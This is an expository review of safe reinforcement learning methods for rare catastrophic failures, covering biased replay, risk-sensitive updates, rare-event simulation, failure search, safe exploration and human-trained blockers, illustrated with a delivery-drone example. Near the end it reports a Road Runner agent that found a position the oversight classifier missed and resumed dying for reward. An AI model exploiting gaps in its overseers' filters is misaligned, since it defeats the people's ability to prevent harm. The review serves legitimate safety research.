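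They tested the scheme in two small grid worlds, with half of all updates coming from replay. In the first, the shortest path to the goal crossed squares that gave a reward of 100 with probability 0.6 and −100 otherwise. The ordinary Q-learning agent took this path, which has the higher average return, while the agent with biased replay went around those squares. In the second, a cliff ran beside the shortest path, and one move in ten went in a random direction. The ordinary Q-learning agent walked along the edge, while the agent with biased replay kept farther away.

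The bad outcomes in these worlds were frequent, and the scheme behaves oddly when they are rare. For the drone with L = 2,000, only the shortcut has a variable reward, so all replay goes there and nearly all of it shows crashes. With v = 0.5, the crash probability appears to be

0.5 × 0.002 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.501

and the shortcut's value is −992. If the true crash rate were one in a million, the value would still be about −990, because the scheme looks at which rewards have occurred and not how often. Even if only one update in 1,000 came from replay, the drone would avoid the shortcut. A single faulty record of a crash could have the same effect.

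### Giving bad surprises more weight

An older method changes the size of the updates instead of the sampling. In *Risk Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, Neuneier and Mihatsch (1998) multiply positive TD errors by 1 − κ and negative ones by 1 + κ, where κ lies between −1 and 1. At κ = 0, this is ordinary Q-learning. A positive κ makes the agent cautious, and as κ approaches 1, its policy approaches the one with the best worst case. The method converges for every κ between −1 and 1, but more slowly near either end.

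For the drone, the estimate settles where

(1 − κ) × 0.998 × (10 − q) = (1 + κ) × 0.002 × (q + 1,990)

At κ = 0.5, bad surprises count three times as much as good ones, and the shortcut's value is about −2, the same value the drone would learn if about 0.6% of its replayed trips were crashes. Any κ above about 0.11 makes the drone take the long route. *Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2013) describes the more general connection, which is that transforming the TD error in effect also transforms the transition probabilities.

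Neuneier and Mihatsch tested the rule on an artificial stock whose price tends to rise but becomes more likely to fall sharply as it gets higher. With larger κ, the agent bought the stock in fewer situations, and the worst-case policy never bought it. They also simulated 10,000 runs each for κ = 0, 0.2 and 0.4 from a state where a crash was likely. Large losses were less frequent at 0.2 and 0.4 than at 0, while the distribution of gains was much the same.

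Szlak and Shamir ran this rule in their own grid worlds. The agent found the safe path around the variable rewards but not the one away from the cliff, even though they tried every κ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. In the cliff world, it either walked along the edge or jumped off immediately to avoid further penalties. Szlak and Shamir suspect that the spread of TD errors there made the right balance hard to find. Biased replay can also target particular actions, whereas κ affects all of them.

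It is hard to say in advance how much caution a given κ will produce. Delétang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2021), in *Model-Free Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, note that the rule has no formal correspondence to the free energy, a standard measure that takes both the average and the spread of outcomes into account. They replaced the fixed factors 1 − κ and 1 + κ with a smooth function of the TD error. If outcomes follow a normal distribution, their rule converges exactly to

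average + (β/2) × variance

where a negative β makes the agent cautious. With uniformly distributed outcomes, however, it settled on the wrong values. The drone's outcomes, a small gain or a huge loss, are even less like a normal distribution.

### Should the designer remove the bias?

Much of the work on prioritized replay treats the bias as an error. *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* (2025), for instance, describes importance weights as a correction for biased value estimates. Li and Okhrin take the same approach to a safety task in *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025), combining their two-part priorities with importance weights and gradually raising β toward 1. Szlak and Shamir, by contrast, want the bias because it produces a cautious policy without changing the stated objective.

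The main disadvantage of replaying failures more often is that the agent behaves as if it had a different objective, and the difference is hidden in the sampling. A learned value of −190 could mean a 10% crash rate with L = 2,000, or a 0.2% crash rate with L = 100,000. An engineer who sees only the reward function and the value can't tell whether the route is dangerous or the replay is biased.

Hidden caution may also fail to respond to better evidence. Suppose new obstacle sensors reduce the drone's crash rate on the shortcut from 1 in 500 to 1 in 50,000. With L = 2,000, the learned values are:

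| Method | 1 crash in 500 trips | 1 crash in 50,000 trips |
|---|---|---|
| True value | 6 | 9.96 |
| Crashes fixed at 10% of replayed shortcut trips | −190 | −190 |
| *Replay For Safety*, v = 0.5 | −992 | −990 |
| Prioritized replay, no correction | −30 | 7.7 |
| Asymmetric weights, κ = 0.5 | −2 | 9.9 |
| Penalty 50 times as large, no replay bias | −190 | 8 |

If crashes make up a fixed share of the replayed transitions, the agent's estimate no longer reflects how often crashes actually happen, so the drone would never use the much safer route. A larger crash penalty makes the drone equally cautious at first but lets it revise its choice of route later. Anyone can also read the penalty in the reward function and dispute it.

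The designer should therefore remove the bias if the agent compares the values of different actions, the penalty already reflects the real loss, and there are enough distinct failures to estimate how often they occur. Bias does less harm in a separate alarm that only has to rank states by danger. Keeping the bias can also be justified when a wrong decision is irreversible and the failure rate is very uncertain, because an unbiased estimate from one or two crashes may be much too optimistic.

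Even then, an explicit form of caution is usually better. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints* (2011) defines risk as the probability of entering an error state and limits it separately from the reward. *Mini-Batch Risk-Averse Deep Q-Learning* (2026) compared an explicit risk measure with a cautious rule of thumb in a robot navigation task. In one comparison, the policy trained with the risk measure earned 10% more reward on average than the risk-neutral policy, and its losses varied slightly less. Although the rule of thumb was meant to be conservative, it had the worst tail of outcomes in scenarios without crashes.

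A designer who wants replay to make the agent more cautious can choose a crash rate above the observed one and set the importance weights to reproduce it. One option is the highest rate compatible with the record at 95% confidence, which is about 0.95% after one crash in 500 shortcut trips. If crashes make up 10% of the replayed shortcut trips, reproducing that rate takes a weight of 0.095 on crashes and 1.101 on safe trips. The shortcut then has a value of about −9, so the drone avoids it. After 100 crashes in 50,000 trips, the upper limit falls to 0.24% and the value rises to 5.3, so the drone takes the shortcut. This lets the designer specify how much caution to add, and the amount decreases as evidence accumulates. But the method needs at least one recorded crash, because reweighting can't add failures that aren't in the buffer.

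## Can rare failures be generated without suffering them?

A simulator can supply the failures that a replay buffer lacks, because a simulated crash uses only computing time. But if the agent crashes on the shortcut once in 500 trips, as it does in reality, nearly all the simulated trips will be uneventful too. The designer has to make failures more common in the simulator than in reality and then correct the agent's learned values for the difference.

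### Raising the failure rate

Frank and colleagues did this for events that the agent cannot influence. They describe the environment as a mixture of two sets of transition probabilities:

P(s′ | s, a) = (1 − p) × f(s′ | s, a) + p × g(s′ | s)

A rare event happens with probability p, and g then determines the next state regardless of the agent's action. Otherwise, f determines the next state, and the action affects it. The method requires the true value of p and a simulator that can replace it with a higher rate, p_sim, but the designer doesn't need to know f or g. Importance weights of p/p_sim for rare events and (1 − p)/(1 − p_sim) for normal transitions correct for the higher rate.

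The best p_sim depends on how much rare events contribute to a state's value:

p_sim = |T| / (|T| + |U|)

Here T is p times the average return that follows a rare event, and U is (1 − p) times the average return that follows a normal transition. The algorithm starts with p_sim at one half in every state. After each simulated step, it updates the state's value with the appropriate weight, then the running estimate of T or U, then p_sim. It keeps p_sim away from 0 and 1 so that both kinds of transition continue to occur.

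Suppose gusts cause all the crashes on the drone's shortcut, and L = 2,000. Crashes contribute 0.002 × (−1,990) = −3.98 to the shortcut's value, and safe trips contribute 9.98. Ignoring signs, crashes make up about 29% of the total, so the simulator should make about 29% of trips crash. After weighting, each crash counts as about −14 and each safe trip as about 14, and the average is still 6. The standard deviation falls from 89 to 12.6, so reaching a standard error of 0.5 takes about 640 simulated trips instead of 32,000.

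The first experiment used random problems with ten ordinary states and one rare-event state. The rare event had a probability of 0.001 per step and an average reward of 10,000, compared with about 1 for an ordinary step. The method estimated values more accurately than ordinary temporal-difference learning, even though the latter received 2,300 times as many transitions. The method did almost as well as an older one that has to know and control every transition probability in the simulator.

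The second experiment simulated ten years of a telecommunications network linking ten North American cities. A fixed policy built the network without spare routes, so any broken link cut off some cities and led to large penalties. Each link failed about once every four years. The algorithm raised the failure rate to about once every 54 days, and its estimate of the policy's value settled quickly. Ordinary TD learning eventually reached the same value, but its estimates fluctuated widely on the way.

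Both experiments only evaluated a fixed policy. In *FIRE*, Siew, Sharma and colleagues (2022) extended the approach to Q-learning, so the agent also learns what to do about failures. Their agent manages small servers near mobile users, such as cars. It decides where to run each user's service and whether to keep a backup on another server, which has its own cost. The agent can't prevent a server from failing, but a backup in the right place avoids most of the cost of a failure. They proved that the tabular version converges to the best policy for the true failure rate, and in simulations based on recorded data it reduced the cost of failures compared with ordinary Q-learning.

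These methods rely on the designer to supply the failure rate. If the true crash rate on the shortcut were 0.004 instead of 0.002, the shortcut's value would be 2, but the simulator would still give 6 and the drone would take the wrong route. When the agent causes its own failures, as when a drone flies into a power line, there is no single rate to raise, so the designer has to find the situations in which the current policy fails.

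### Searching for conditions in which the agent fails

Uesato and colleagues trained a network to predict the probability that an agent fails from a given starting condition. This condition was the shape of the track for a simulated car and the starting pose for a simulated humanoid. To find a failure, they drew many starting conditions, ran the agent from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this with new draws until the agent failed.

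The predictor was hard to train because the finished humanoid rarely fell. It therefore learned from failures earlier in the agent's training, when the agent failed more often. The predictor also received the agent's stage of training as an input, so it could learn both which conditions are difficult and how the agent had improved.

| Median number of episodes needed | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
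| To find one failure by random testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| To find one failure with the predictor | 5 | 33 |
| To estimate the failure rate within a factor of 3 by random testing | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| To estimate the failure rate within a factor of 3 with the predictor | 750 | 15,000 |

The failure-rate rows give the number of episodes needed for 95% confidence instead of a median. In computing time, the search was 27 times as fast as random testing for the car and 61 times as fast for the humanoid, including the time to train the predictor.

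They also tried restarting the humanoid from every condition in which it had failed during training. This usually found a failure after about 10,000 episodes, but one of the five agents had learned to handle all of those conditions and still failed in others. Learning to handle every failure in its replay buffer therefore doesn't guarantee that an agent is safe.

Estimating a failure rate requires a different sampling rule from finding a single failure. The most precise estimate comes from drawing each condition in proportion to

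P(x) × √c(x)

where P(x) is how often the condition normally occurs. Suppose 1% of shortcut trips start in gusty weather, with a crash probability of 19%, and the rest start in calm weather, with a crash probability of 0.01%. The overall rate is then 0.2%. The rule raises the share of gusty trips to about 31% and needs only a tenth as many trips as random testing. If the tester drew conditions in proportion to P(x) × c(x) instead, 95% of trips would be gusty, but the estimate would be no more precise than with random testing. The rare crashes in calm weather would have such large weights that they would cancel the benefit.

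A more precise estimate also helps a designer choose between policies. Among 50 versions of the humanoid, 36 never fell during random testing, so the test could not rank those 36. With the predictor, the designers could select a policy more than three times as reliable as the one chosen by random testing.

The main assumption is that weaker agents fail in ways related to the finished agent's failures. This is doubtful for the drone, whose early and late crashes have different causes. Uesato and colleagues suggest running random testing alongside the search, which at most doubles the amount of testing and provides a fallback if the predictor is poor, though random testing will still miss a sufficiently rare failure.

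Corso, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation*, also object that a search for failures may keep finding the same kind. If the drone fails in strong crosswinds, the search may generate only crosswinds and miss the drone's failures in fog. They therefore train and combine several sampling policies. These policies control disturbances throughout an episode, such as a pedestrian's movements or sensor noise, instead of only its starting condition.

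On a simulated pendulum, their method captured several kinds of failure and estimated the failure rate more accurately than random sampling. But it relies on a graded measure of risk. Early in training, it counts the riskiest fraction of episodes as failures, then gradually raises the threshold until only actual failures count. Uesato and colleagues argue that this kind of approach works poorly if the only signal from each episode is whether the agent crashed.

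### Restarting where performance is poor

A simulator can also put the agent back into a difficult state, so that it doesn't have to complete the whole approach each time. Gros, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Through Regret and State Restorations in Evaluation Stages*, use regular safety tests to choose these states. Their method, RARE, repeats four steps:

1. The agent trains and saves states that are unfamiliar or where its value estimates are inconsistent.
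2. The algorithm discards some of the saved states but keeps a varied selection.
3. It runs the current policy many times from each remaining state to measure, for example, how often the agent reaches its goal.
4. It starts more training episodes in states with high regret, or replays experience from those episodes more often.

Regret is the gap between the best possible performance from a state and the current performance. The algorithm estimates the best possible performance using the best result it has seen in similar states. If a drone gets through a narrow passage 58% of the time and no policy could do better than 60%, more practice there is nearly useless. A passage where it succeeds 70% of the time but could reach 95% deserves more practice, although it looks safer. On a map designed to test this, a version of the algorithm that didn't use regret spent too much training on cells where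 no policy could do well.

Most of the experiments involved steering a car through a grid without hitting the walls. On one map, RARE reached the goal with a probability of 0.74, compared with 0.50 for a deep Q-network and 0.65 for Go-Explore, which restarts from rarely visited states without measuring safety. On an easier map, RARE did about as well as the deep Q-network. The reported averages leave out training runs in which the agent never learned to reach the goal, so they don't show how reliably each method works.

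RARE's tests are also too coarse to detect very rare failures. During training, they estimated the probability of reaching the goal to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence. A state from which one trip in 500 ends in a crash would look the same as a safe one.

### Predicting a failure from its stages

Cheng and Weare (2024) show why starting near danger can save so much data in *The surprising efficiency of temporal difference learning for rare event prediction*. A Monte Carlo estimate counts how many complete episodes end in failure. Temporal difference (TD) learning can instead combine transitions from different episodes. If some flights drift toward a power line and others start close to it and crash, TD learning can connect the two even if no single flight did both.

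Suppose a drone crashes only if ten things go wrong in succession. Each has a one-in-eight chance of following the one before, and otherwise the drone returns to safety. The probability of a crash is then (1/8)¹⁰, or about one in a billion. Corso and colleagues calculate that estimating a probability this small to within 10% takes about 100 billion complete trials. If the simulator can start the drone at any stage, about 7,000 short trials per stage, or 70,000 in total, give the same precision.

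Cheng and Weare proved a general result of this kind for least-squares TD, which uses all the recorded transitions to solve for every state's value at once. In their problems, the number of complete episodes that Monte Carlo needs can grow exponentially with the number of states n, but the data TD needs for a given relative accuracy grow no faster than n³. The proof assumes that likely steps connect the states and that long jumps are very unlikely. In their test problem, each move to a neighboring state had a probability of at least 13%, however rare the final event was.

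The result also requires starting states to be spread fairly evenly. When Cheng and Weare drew them according to how often the system naturally visited each state, the error grew exponentially again. With 80 states, the method usually could not produce an estimate because it had no data from some states. An agent that learns from its own ordinary flights faces this problem, but a simulator with adjustable starting points can avoid it.

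The theorem covers only the evaluation of a fixed policy with a separate table entry for each state, not neural networks or policies that change during training. It also gives no advantage for a failure without warning stages, such as a crash caused by a gust that can hit the drone at any moment.

### Learning what is dangerous before learning the task

In *Reconnaissance for Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints* (2021), Maeda, Watahiki and colleagues use generated dangers to train a separate "threat function." It estimates how dangerous an action is in a given state if the agent then follows a fixed baseline policy. After this training, the agent learns its task using only actions whose predicted threat is low enough. If there are none, it takes the least threatening action.

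An earlier version, *Reconnaissance and Planning algorithm for constrained MDP*, describes the training in detail. The simulator places the agent near a single obstacle, moves both partly at random for five steps, and records whether they collide. For a scene with several obstacles, the algorithm adds up the separate threats. The probability of hitting at least one obstacle cannot exceed this sum, so three obstacles with collision probabilities of 0.1%, 0.05% and 0.02% give a combined threat of at most 0.17%.

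To keep the accident probability below a limit c over a task of T steps, the strictest version of the rule allows only actions with a threat of at most c/T. For a 1% limit over 100 steps, the threshold is 0.01%. The guarantee holds only if the baseline policy is safe enough and the threat estimates are correct. The experiments used a partly random baseline and a neural network, so they tested the method without a strict guarantee.

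In one task, the agent had to leave a room without hitting randomly moving obstacles. It trained with eight obstacles and was then tested with other numbers:

| Method | Crash rate, 3 obstacles | Crash rate, 8 obstacles | Crash rate, 15 obstacles | Reward, 15 obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat function | 0% | 0% | 2% | 33.0 |
| Planning three steps ahead | 5% | 20% | 45% | 36.6 |
| Deep Q-network, small crash penalty | 4% | 38% | 66% | 16.5 |
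| Deep Q-network, large crash penalty | 17% | 24% | 51% | −16.8 |

The threat function transferred well because it had learned about each obstacle separately. Planning ahead earned slightly more reward with 15 obstacles but crashed far more often, and in the original eight-obstacle task it took 285 seconds of computing per episode instead of about one. However, the obstacles in every test moved much like those in the simulator that trained the threat function, so the experiment shows only that the agent can handle more of a familiar hazard.

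### Removing uneventful steps

Even a simulated drive that ends in a crash consists mostly of ordinary driving. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) remove the ordinary steps from the training data. They train the surrounding traffic to make maneuvers that test an automated car, and leave the car's own driving policy unchanged.

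One algorithm keeps a step only if a measure of danger indicates that a crash could follow within a short time, such as one second. It then connects the remaining steps, so the result of a crash passes directly from each critical state to the previous one.

Removing a step does not bias the policy gradient if no action by the surrounding cars at that step could change the chance of a crash. Such a step contributes zero to the gradient on average, but its contribution in any one episode can be large, so keeping it only adds noise. This argument depends on identifying the critical steps correctly. If a maneuver makes a crash likely ten seconds later but the measure of criticality covers only the next second, the algorithm may discard the step that led to the crash.

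In one experiment, a network controlled the eight cars nearest to the test car and received a reward for causing a crash. The algorithm removed 99.3% of the steps from the training data, including every step of 80.5% of the episodes. The network learned to cause crashes from the remaining steps, while the same learning method made no progress with the full data.

For safety testing, Feng and colleagues wanted to measure the crash rate, not just cause crashes. They trained the simulated traffic with a reward for reducing the variance of the estimated rate, and corrected each result with importance weights. On a simulated two-lane highway, the car crashed in about one in six million tests in normal traffic and one in 310 in the trained traffic. An average crash in the trained traffic therefore counted as about 1/20,000 of a crash in the estimate.

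Reaching the chosen precision took 190 million tests in normal traffic and an average of 91,000 in the trained traffic, about 2,100 times fewer. The trained traffic also sped up testing of a second driving system by a factor of about 1,000, without retraining. Across all experiments, the reported speedups ranged from 1,000 to 100,000 times. These speedups apply to measuring a car's safety, not to teaching it to drive safely.

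Later work applies the idea to other uses. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) starts simulations in critical states and adapts the tests to the vehicle. *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* (2026) also trains the driving agent, which learns to stay safe and efficient against an adversary that learns to exploit its weaknesses at safety-critical moments. The paper argues that a less focused adversary may waste effort on disturbances that don't lead to dangerous situations, making training less effective.

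### How many harmless trials are enough?

The question has a theoretical answer in a simple case called bandit learning with catastrophes. A designer must choose one of K policies to deploy, and the deployed policy must almost never cause a catastrophe. The designer can first try the policies in an exploration phase where catastrophes do no harm. For example, the situations might be simulated, or human overseers might judge proposed actions that are never carried out.

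Suppose rewards lie between 0 and b, and the designer can tolerate a catastrophe with probability of about τ. A penalty of 1/τ per catastrophe expresses this. If the designer draws situations as often as they occur in deployment, a standard algorithm finds a policy within a margin m of the best one, with confidence 1 − d, after a number of trials proportional to

K × (b + 1/τ)² × ln(1/d) / m²

1/τ grows as the catastrophes that matter become rarer. The designer can reduce the number of trials by guessing which situations lead to catastrophes and drawing extra trials from them. The guess can be rough, but for every policy, each situation's share of the extra trials must be at least 1/a of its true share of that policy's catastrophes. If a = 10 and power lines cause half of a policy's crashes, at least 5% of the extra trials must involve power lines.

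The designer uses importance weights and caps the weighted penalty at a × (b + m). The number of trials is then proportional to

K × (b + a(b + m))² × ln(1/d) / m²

which no longer depends on τ. The cap is safe if at least one available policy never causes a catastrophe. That policy scores at least zero, so any policy within m of the best must have an average penalty below b + m. The condition on a ensures that the cap cannot hide a larger true penalty.

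With b = 1, m = 0.1, a = 10 and τ = 1/10,000, the squared term falls from about 100 million to 144, a factor of almost 700,000. Most of this reduction comes from using a pessimistic formula for ordinary sampling. If the policies being compared cause catastrophes with a probability close to τ, their penalties have a variance of about 1/τ, or 10,000, instead of 100 million, so a better analysis would put the reduction closer to a factor of 70.

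The guarantee fails if the guess leaves out a hazard completely. If kite strings cause 1% of the drone's crashes and the designer never generates a kite string, no finite value of *a* satisfies the condition. The designer also has to know how often each situation will occur in deployment, and the exploration phase must be harmless, which it would not be if the system could act outside its simulation.

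### From the simulator to the real world

Feng and colleagues tested their method with a real automated car on a 4-kilometer highway track and an urban test track. The car reacted to virtual traffic from a simulator as if it were real, so it could face dangerous maneuvers without real collisions. Using a real car also avoided errors from simulating its motion.

The other road users were still simulated. Feng and colleagues call their crash estimates unbiased because the expected value is the same as in normal simulated traffic, which the team built from recordings of real driving. If that traffic model makes sudden braking too rare, the faster test will reproduce the error, however precise its estimates are. Importance weights correct for the difference between the trained traffic and the normal simulated traffic, but not for the difference between simulated and real roads.

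A generated failure can also be misleading if the simulator makes failure too easy. If the simulator exaggerates how far a gust pushes the drone, a search will find many crashes that would not really happen, and training on them will make the drone avoid safe routes. Uesato and colleagues limit their search to starting conditions that the simulator would produce anyway. This excludes impossible starting poses, but the simulator may still mispredict what happens next.

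A small omission from the simulator can change the drone's decision. Suppose the simulator correctly models the hazards that cause one crash in 500 shortcut trips, but omits a hazard that causes one crash in 1,000. With L = 2,000, the simulated value of the shortcut is 6 and the true value is 4, so the drone takes the shortcut when it should take the long route. Running more simulated trips would not correct the error, because the estimate would converge to 6.

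The operator would need about 3,000 real shortcut trips for a 95% chance of running into the missing hazard at least once. Near misses may reveal it sooner if the drone records them and they happen much more often than crashes. The operator can compare their frequency and location with the simulator's predictions. A cluster where the simulator predicts none would show where the simulator is incomplete.

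## Can an agent avoid a catastrophe it has never experienced?

A simulator can supply failures only for hazards its designers included. When a drone meets a new hazard in the real world, it has to avoid even the first crash. It can't do this without some added assumption, because records of past actions contain no information about an action nobody has tried.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) gives a minimal example called "Heaven or Hell." An agent has two actions. One leads to high reward forever (Heaven) and the other to low reward forever (Hell), and nothing indicates which is which. In one possible world the first action leads to Heaven, and in another it leads to Hell. The agent has the same information in both worlds, so it chooses the first action with the same probability p in each. It ends up in Hell with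 probability 1 − p in the first world and p in the second. At least one of these is 1/2 or more, so no learning rule can keep the chance of Hell below 1/2 in both worlds.

The agent could avoid Hell by always taking a third action with a known, modest reward, but then it would never find Heaven. Similarly, a drone that flies only familiar routes avoids the dangers of unfamiliar ones but never finds a better route.

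Many theoretical guarantees sidestep the problem by assuming that the agent can recover from any mistake or that someone resets it regularly. Others judge the agent only by how well it acts from its current state onward. By that standard, an agent in Hell performs perfectly, since all its remaining actions are equally bad. If failures are irreversible, the agent needs information from somewhere else:

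| Approach | Source of information about danger | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Reachability | A prior belief about how the environment works | The belief is roughly correct |
| Conservative safety critic | Failures during training | Some failures are acceptable |
| Pretrained safety policy | A simulator or a harmless task | Danger works the same way in both settings |
| Human blocking | A person who watches the agent | The person recognizes danger in time |
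| Asking for help | A mentor's actions | The mentor is safe, and safe actions carry over to similar states |

### Going only where the agent can return

Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, define safety by whether the agent can return home. This definition covers traps as well as crashes, because an undamaged rover at the bottom of a steep crater can't return home, and neither can a crashed drone.

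The agent starts with a belief, which is a probability distribution over the ways the environment might work. It explores until an operator recalls it at some random time. An exploration policy is δ-safe if there is a return policy for which

Pr(the agent gets home after the recall) ≥ δ

The condition applies to whole policies because risk builds up over repeated visits. Suppose the crash rate on the shortcut is one in 500 under the drone's belief, and the operator requires δ = 0.99. The drone may then fly the shortcut five times before the recall but not six, since 0.998⁵ is just above 0.99 and 0.998⁶ is below it.

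An agent can also fail to get home even when a way home exists. Suppose it knows that exactly one of two paths leads home but has no idea which, and the other is a dead end it can't leave. The agent then has only a 50% chance of getting home.

Moldovan and Abbeel proved that deciding whether a δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is efficient in every case. Their method enforces a stricter condition that is easier to compute. It subtracts a penalty for uncertainty about each transition, which preserves the safety guarantee but rules out some δ-safe policies.

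They tested the method on elevation data from a two-square-kilometer area of Mars. A simulated rover could go down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5 degrees. They measured how much it reduced its uncertainty about the terrain:

| Required probability of return | Reduction in uncertainty (entropy) |
|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 |
| 0.90 | 12,660 |
| 0.70 | 35,975 |
| No requirement | 3,214 |

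The rover with no safety requirement soon got stuck in a crater, so it learned less than the most cautious rover. Safety and exploration don't always conflict when a mistake ends the exploration. But the best result came from accepting up to a 30% chance of losing the rover, and exploration was impossible if the rover had to be guaranteed to get back.

*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) tested a later method at the same Martian coordinates. The method requires each step to be safe and to leave a safe way back. An agent that ignored the way back quickly reached a place with no safe path to its next target. The full method explored more than 80% of the area the rover could safely reach.

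All of this depends on the drone's belief. If that belief leaves out power lines, the drone will calculate a high probability of getting home along a route full of them.

### Treating unfamiliar actions as dangerous

Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020) use no prior belief in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*. Their agent's only safety signal is 1 when it fails and 0 otherwise. They deliberately train the safety critic so that Q_C, its estimate of an action's failure probability, is too high.

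The critic's loss function includes the usual squared error between its estimate and a target y, which comes from the next observed step. An extra term, with strength α, raises the estimate for actions the current policy would choose and lowers it for actions in the replay buffer. If a table stores the estimates, setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives

Q_C = y + α × (π/β − 1)

Here π is the probability that the policy takes the action in that state, and β is the action's share of the recorded actions there. If π is 50% and β is 5%, the estimate is 9α above the target. The estimate can be up to α below the target for an action the policy no longer takes, but its average over actions, weighted by π, is never below the target.

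Before each step, the agent draws an action from its policy and checks whether the estimated danger is below a threshold. If not, it draws again, up to 100 times. If no action passes, it takes the one with the lowest estimate.

Bharadhwaj and colleagues also limit how much the policy can change in one update, and prove that the new policy's failure probability is, with high probability, at most

χ + ζ − Δ/(1 − γ) + √(2D) × γ × ε_C / (1 − γ)²

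The designer chooses χ, the permitted failure probability, and D, the permitted policy change. ζ is the sampling error in the measured failure rate, and Δ is the critic's average overestimate. ε_C is the largest change in expected danger that the new policy's choice of action causes in any state.

The last term can make the bound useless. With γ = 0.99 and D = 0.01, it is about 1,400 × ε_C. Unless ε_C is tiny, Δ has to be about 14 times as large as ε_C to cancel it. A larger overestimate lowers the bound, but it also makes the agent reject more actions that are safe.

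In simulated robot tasks, such as walking without falling and pushing a block without toppling it, the method reduced failure rates by up to 50% compared with earlier safe exploration methods and earned similar or better rewards. Even with χ set to zero, the agent failed quite a few times early on because the critic was still inaccurate. The failure rate dropped below the chosen limit after about 500 episodes.

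As Bharadhwaj and colleagues acknowledge, an agent that learns about danger only from failures has to fail a few times. Their critic makes later failures rarer, but it can't reliably prevent the first. They prove that if χ shrinks in proportion to 1/√t, where t is the number of steps so far, total failures grow no faster than √t. Training four times as long would then at most double the bound on failures.

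The critic's extra caution applies to unfamiliar actions, so it wouldn't help much with a rare danger on a familiar route. After 300 safe trips on the shortcut, the drone has chosen the shortcut in most of its records. The ratio π/β is then close to 1, and the estimated danger is close to the observed crash rate of zero.

### Learning safety where mistakes are cheap

*Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* (Pecqueux-Guézénec, Doncieux and Perrin-Gilbert, 2025) moves the failures into a simulator. The method relies on the laws of motion usually being the same everywhere, so a drone that can recover from a steep tilt in one place can do so in another. A safety policy trains in simulation from many starting states and learns to return to a stable condition. It then stays fixed while a second policy learns to reach goals.

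At each step, the algorithm estimates how long the safety policy would need to restore stability, based on the worst 10% of its predictions. In a task where a cart balances a pole, the safety policy takes over when the estimate exceeds 70 steps and gives back control when it falls to 30. The safety policy also takes over when a learned estimate of the remaining safety margin gets too small.

In the cart task, the worst of 12 runs had 27 failures in 500,000 steps. In a drone task, the worst of nine runs had seven failures in a million steps. Some runs had none. The drone reached almost as many goals as an ordinary agent, but the cart reached only 70% of its goals, compared with 98% for an ordinary agent. When the researchers set both thresholds to 30 steps, the cart never failed but reached very few goals.

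The number of failures depended mainly on the pretraining. Of four safety policies for the cart that differed only in their random seeds, one led to no failures in three runs, while the worst led to more than 25 in one run. Every failure happened after the safety policy had taken over, so the switch came too late. In a typical case, the networks' estimates of the danger differed widely just beforehand, which suggests that the safety policy had too little training in such states. Both phases took place in simulation, so the experiment didn't test what happens when the simulator doesn't match the real machine.

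Grbic and Risi (2021), in *Safer Reinforcement Learning through Transferable Instinct Networks*, produce failures on purpose. They train a policy on a task without hazards, freeze it, and then add hazards, so that it runs into them often. A second network, the "instinct," learns from these collisions when to override the policy. It chooses a number m between 0 and 1, and the agent carries out

m × policy's action + (1 − m) × instinct's action

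The instinct then protects a new, untrained policy on other tasks, where it substantially reduced safety violations. This is a good way to get useful failures, because a drone that already flies well but ignores power lines will crash into them. The method assumes that hazards look the same in every task.

An approximate model can also replace the practice. *Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Regularization for Safe Control of Critical Systems* (Tian, Hamedmoghadam and colleagues, 2024) starts with a controller that uses such a model to plan within fixed safety limits. The learning agent gradually gains influence in the states where it has enough experience. In simulated tasks such as controlling blood sugar, training stayed safe even when the model's parameters were off by more than 60%. But the designers supplied the safety limits, so the agent never had to discover what was dangerous.

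### A person who blocks dangerous actions

A person can often recognize a danger that the agent has never met. Saunders and colleagues, whose Pong measurements showed an agent repeatedly returning to forbidden moves, tested human oversight on three Atari games:

1. A person watched a slowed-down game for about four hours, blocked catastrophic actions and substituted safe ones. The agent received a penalty for each blocked attempt.
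2. A classifier called the Blocker learned to imitate the person's decisions. The researchers set its threshold so that it would rather block a safe action than miss a catastrophic one.
3. The Blocker took over permanently, and the game ran at normal speed.

| Game | Catastrophe | Result with oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | Paddle close to the bottom of the screen | No catastrophes |
| Space Invaders | Shooting one's own barriers | No catastrophes |
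| Road Runner | Losing a life on the first level | One per 10,000 frames, compared with one per 200 without oversight |

Without oversight, agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. The Pong Blocker stopped every catastrophe by agents it had not trained with, including an agent previously rewarded for causing them.

Road Runner was harder because there were more ways to die and because an agent that lost a life at the right moment could replay part of the first level and score more points. An early version of the Blocker prevented most deaths until, after 16 million frames, the agent found that it could wait in the top right corner for its pursuer. The Blocker didn't classify this unusual position as dangerous, and deaths rose almost to the level without oversight. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting labels in the training data, which cut the death rate by a factor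 of 20. A filter that works at the start of training can therefore fail later, because the agent keeps trying new behavior and gets rewarded for whatever the filter misses.

In these tests, the human overseer could prevent every catastrophe at the last moment. If the decision that makes a catastrophe unavoidable comes much earlier, the overseer has to understand the task well enough to recognize that decision.

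Labeling also becomes more expensive as catastrophes get rarer. If a person needs t seconds per observation, one observation in ρ is a catastrophic attempt, and the Blocker needs N examples of such attempts, the total time is

C = t × ρ × N

For Pong, the labeling time was 0.8 × 166 × 120 seconds, or a little over four hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, ρ rose to about 100,000. If the agent had been that careful from the start, labeling would have taken 110 days. For a drone that makes one fatal mistake in 500 ten-second flights, collecting 120 examples of fatal mistakes would take 60,000 flights, or about 167 hours of watching at normal speed.

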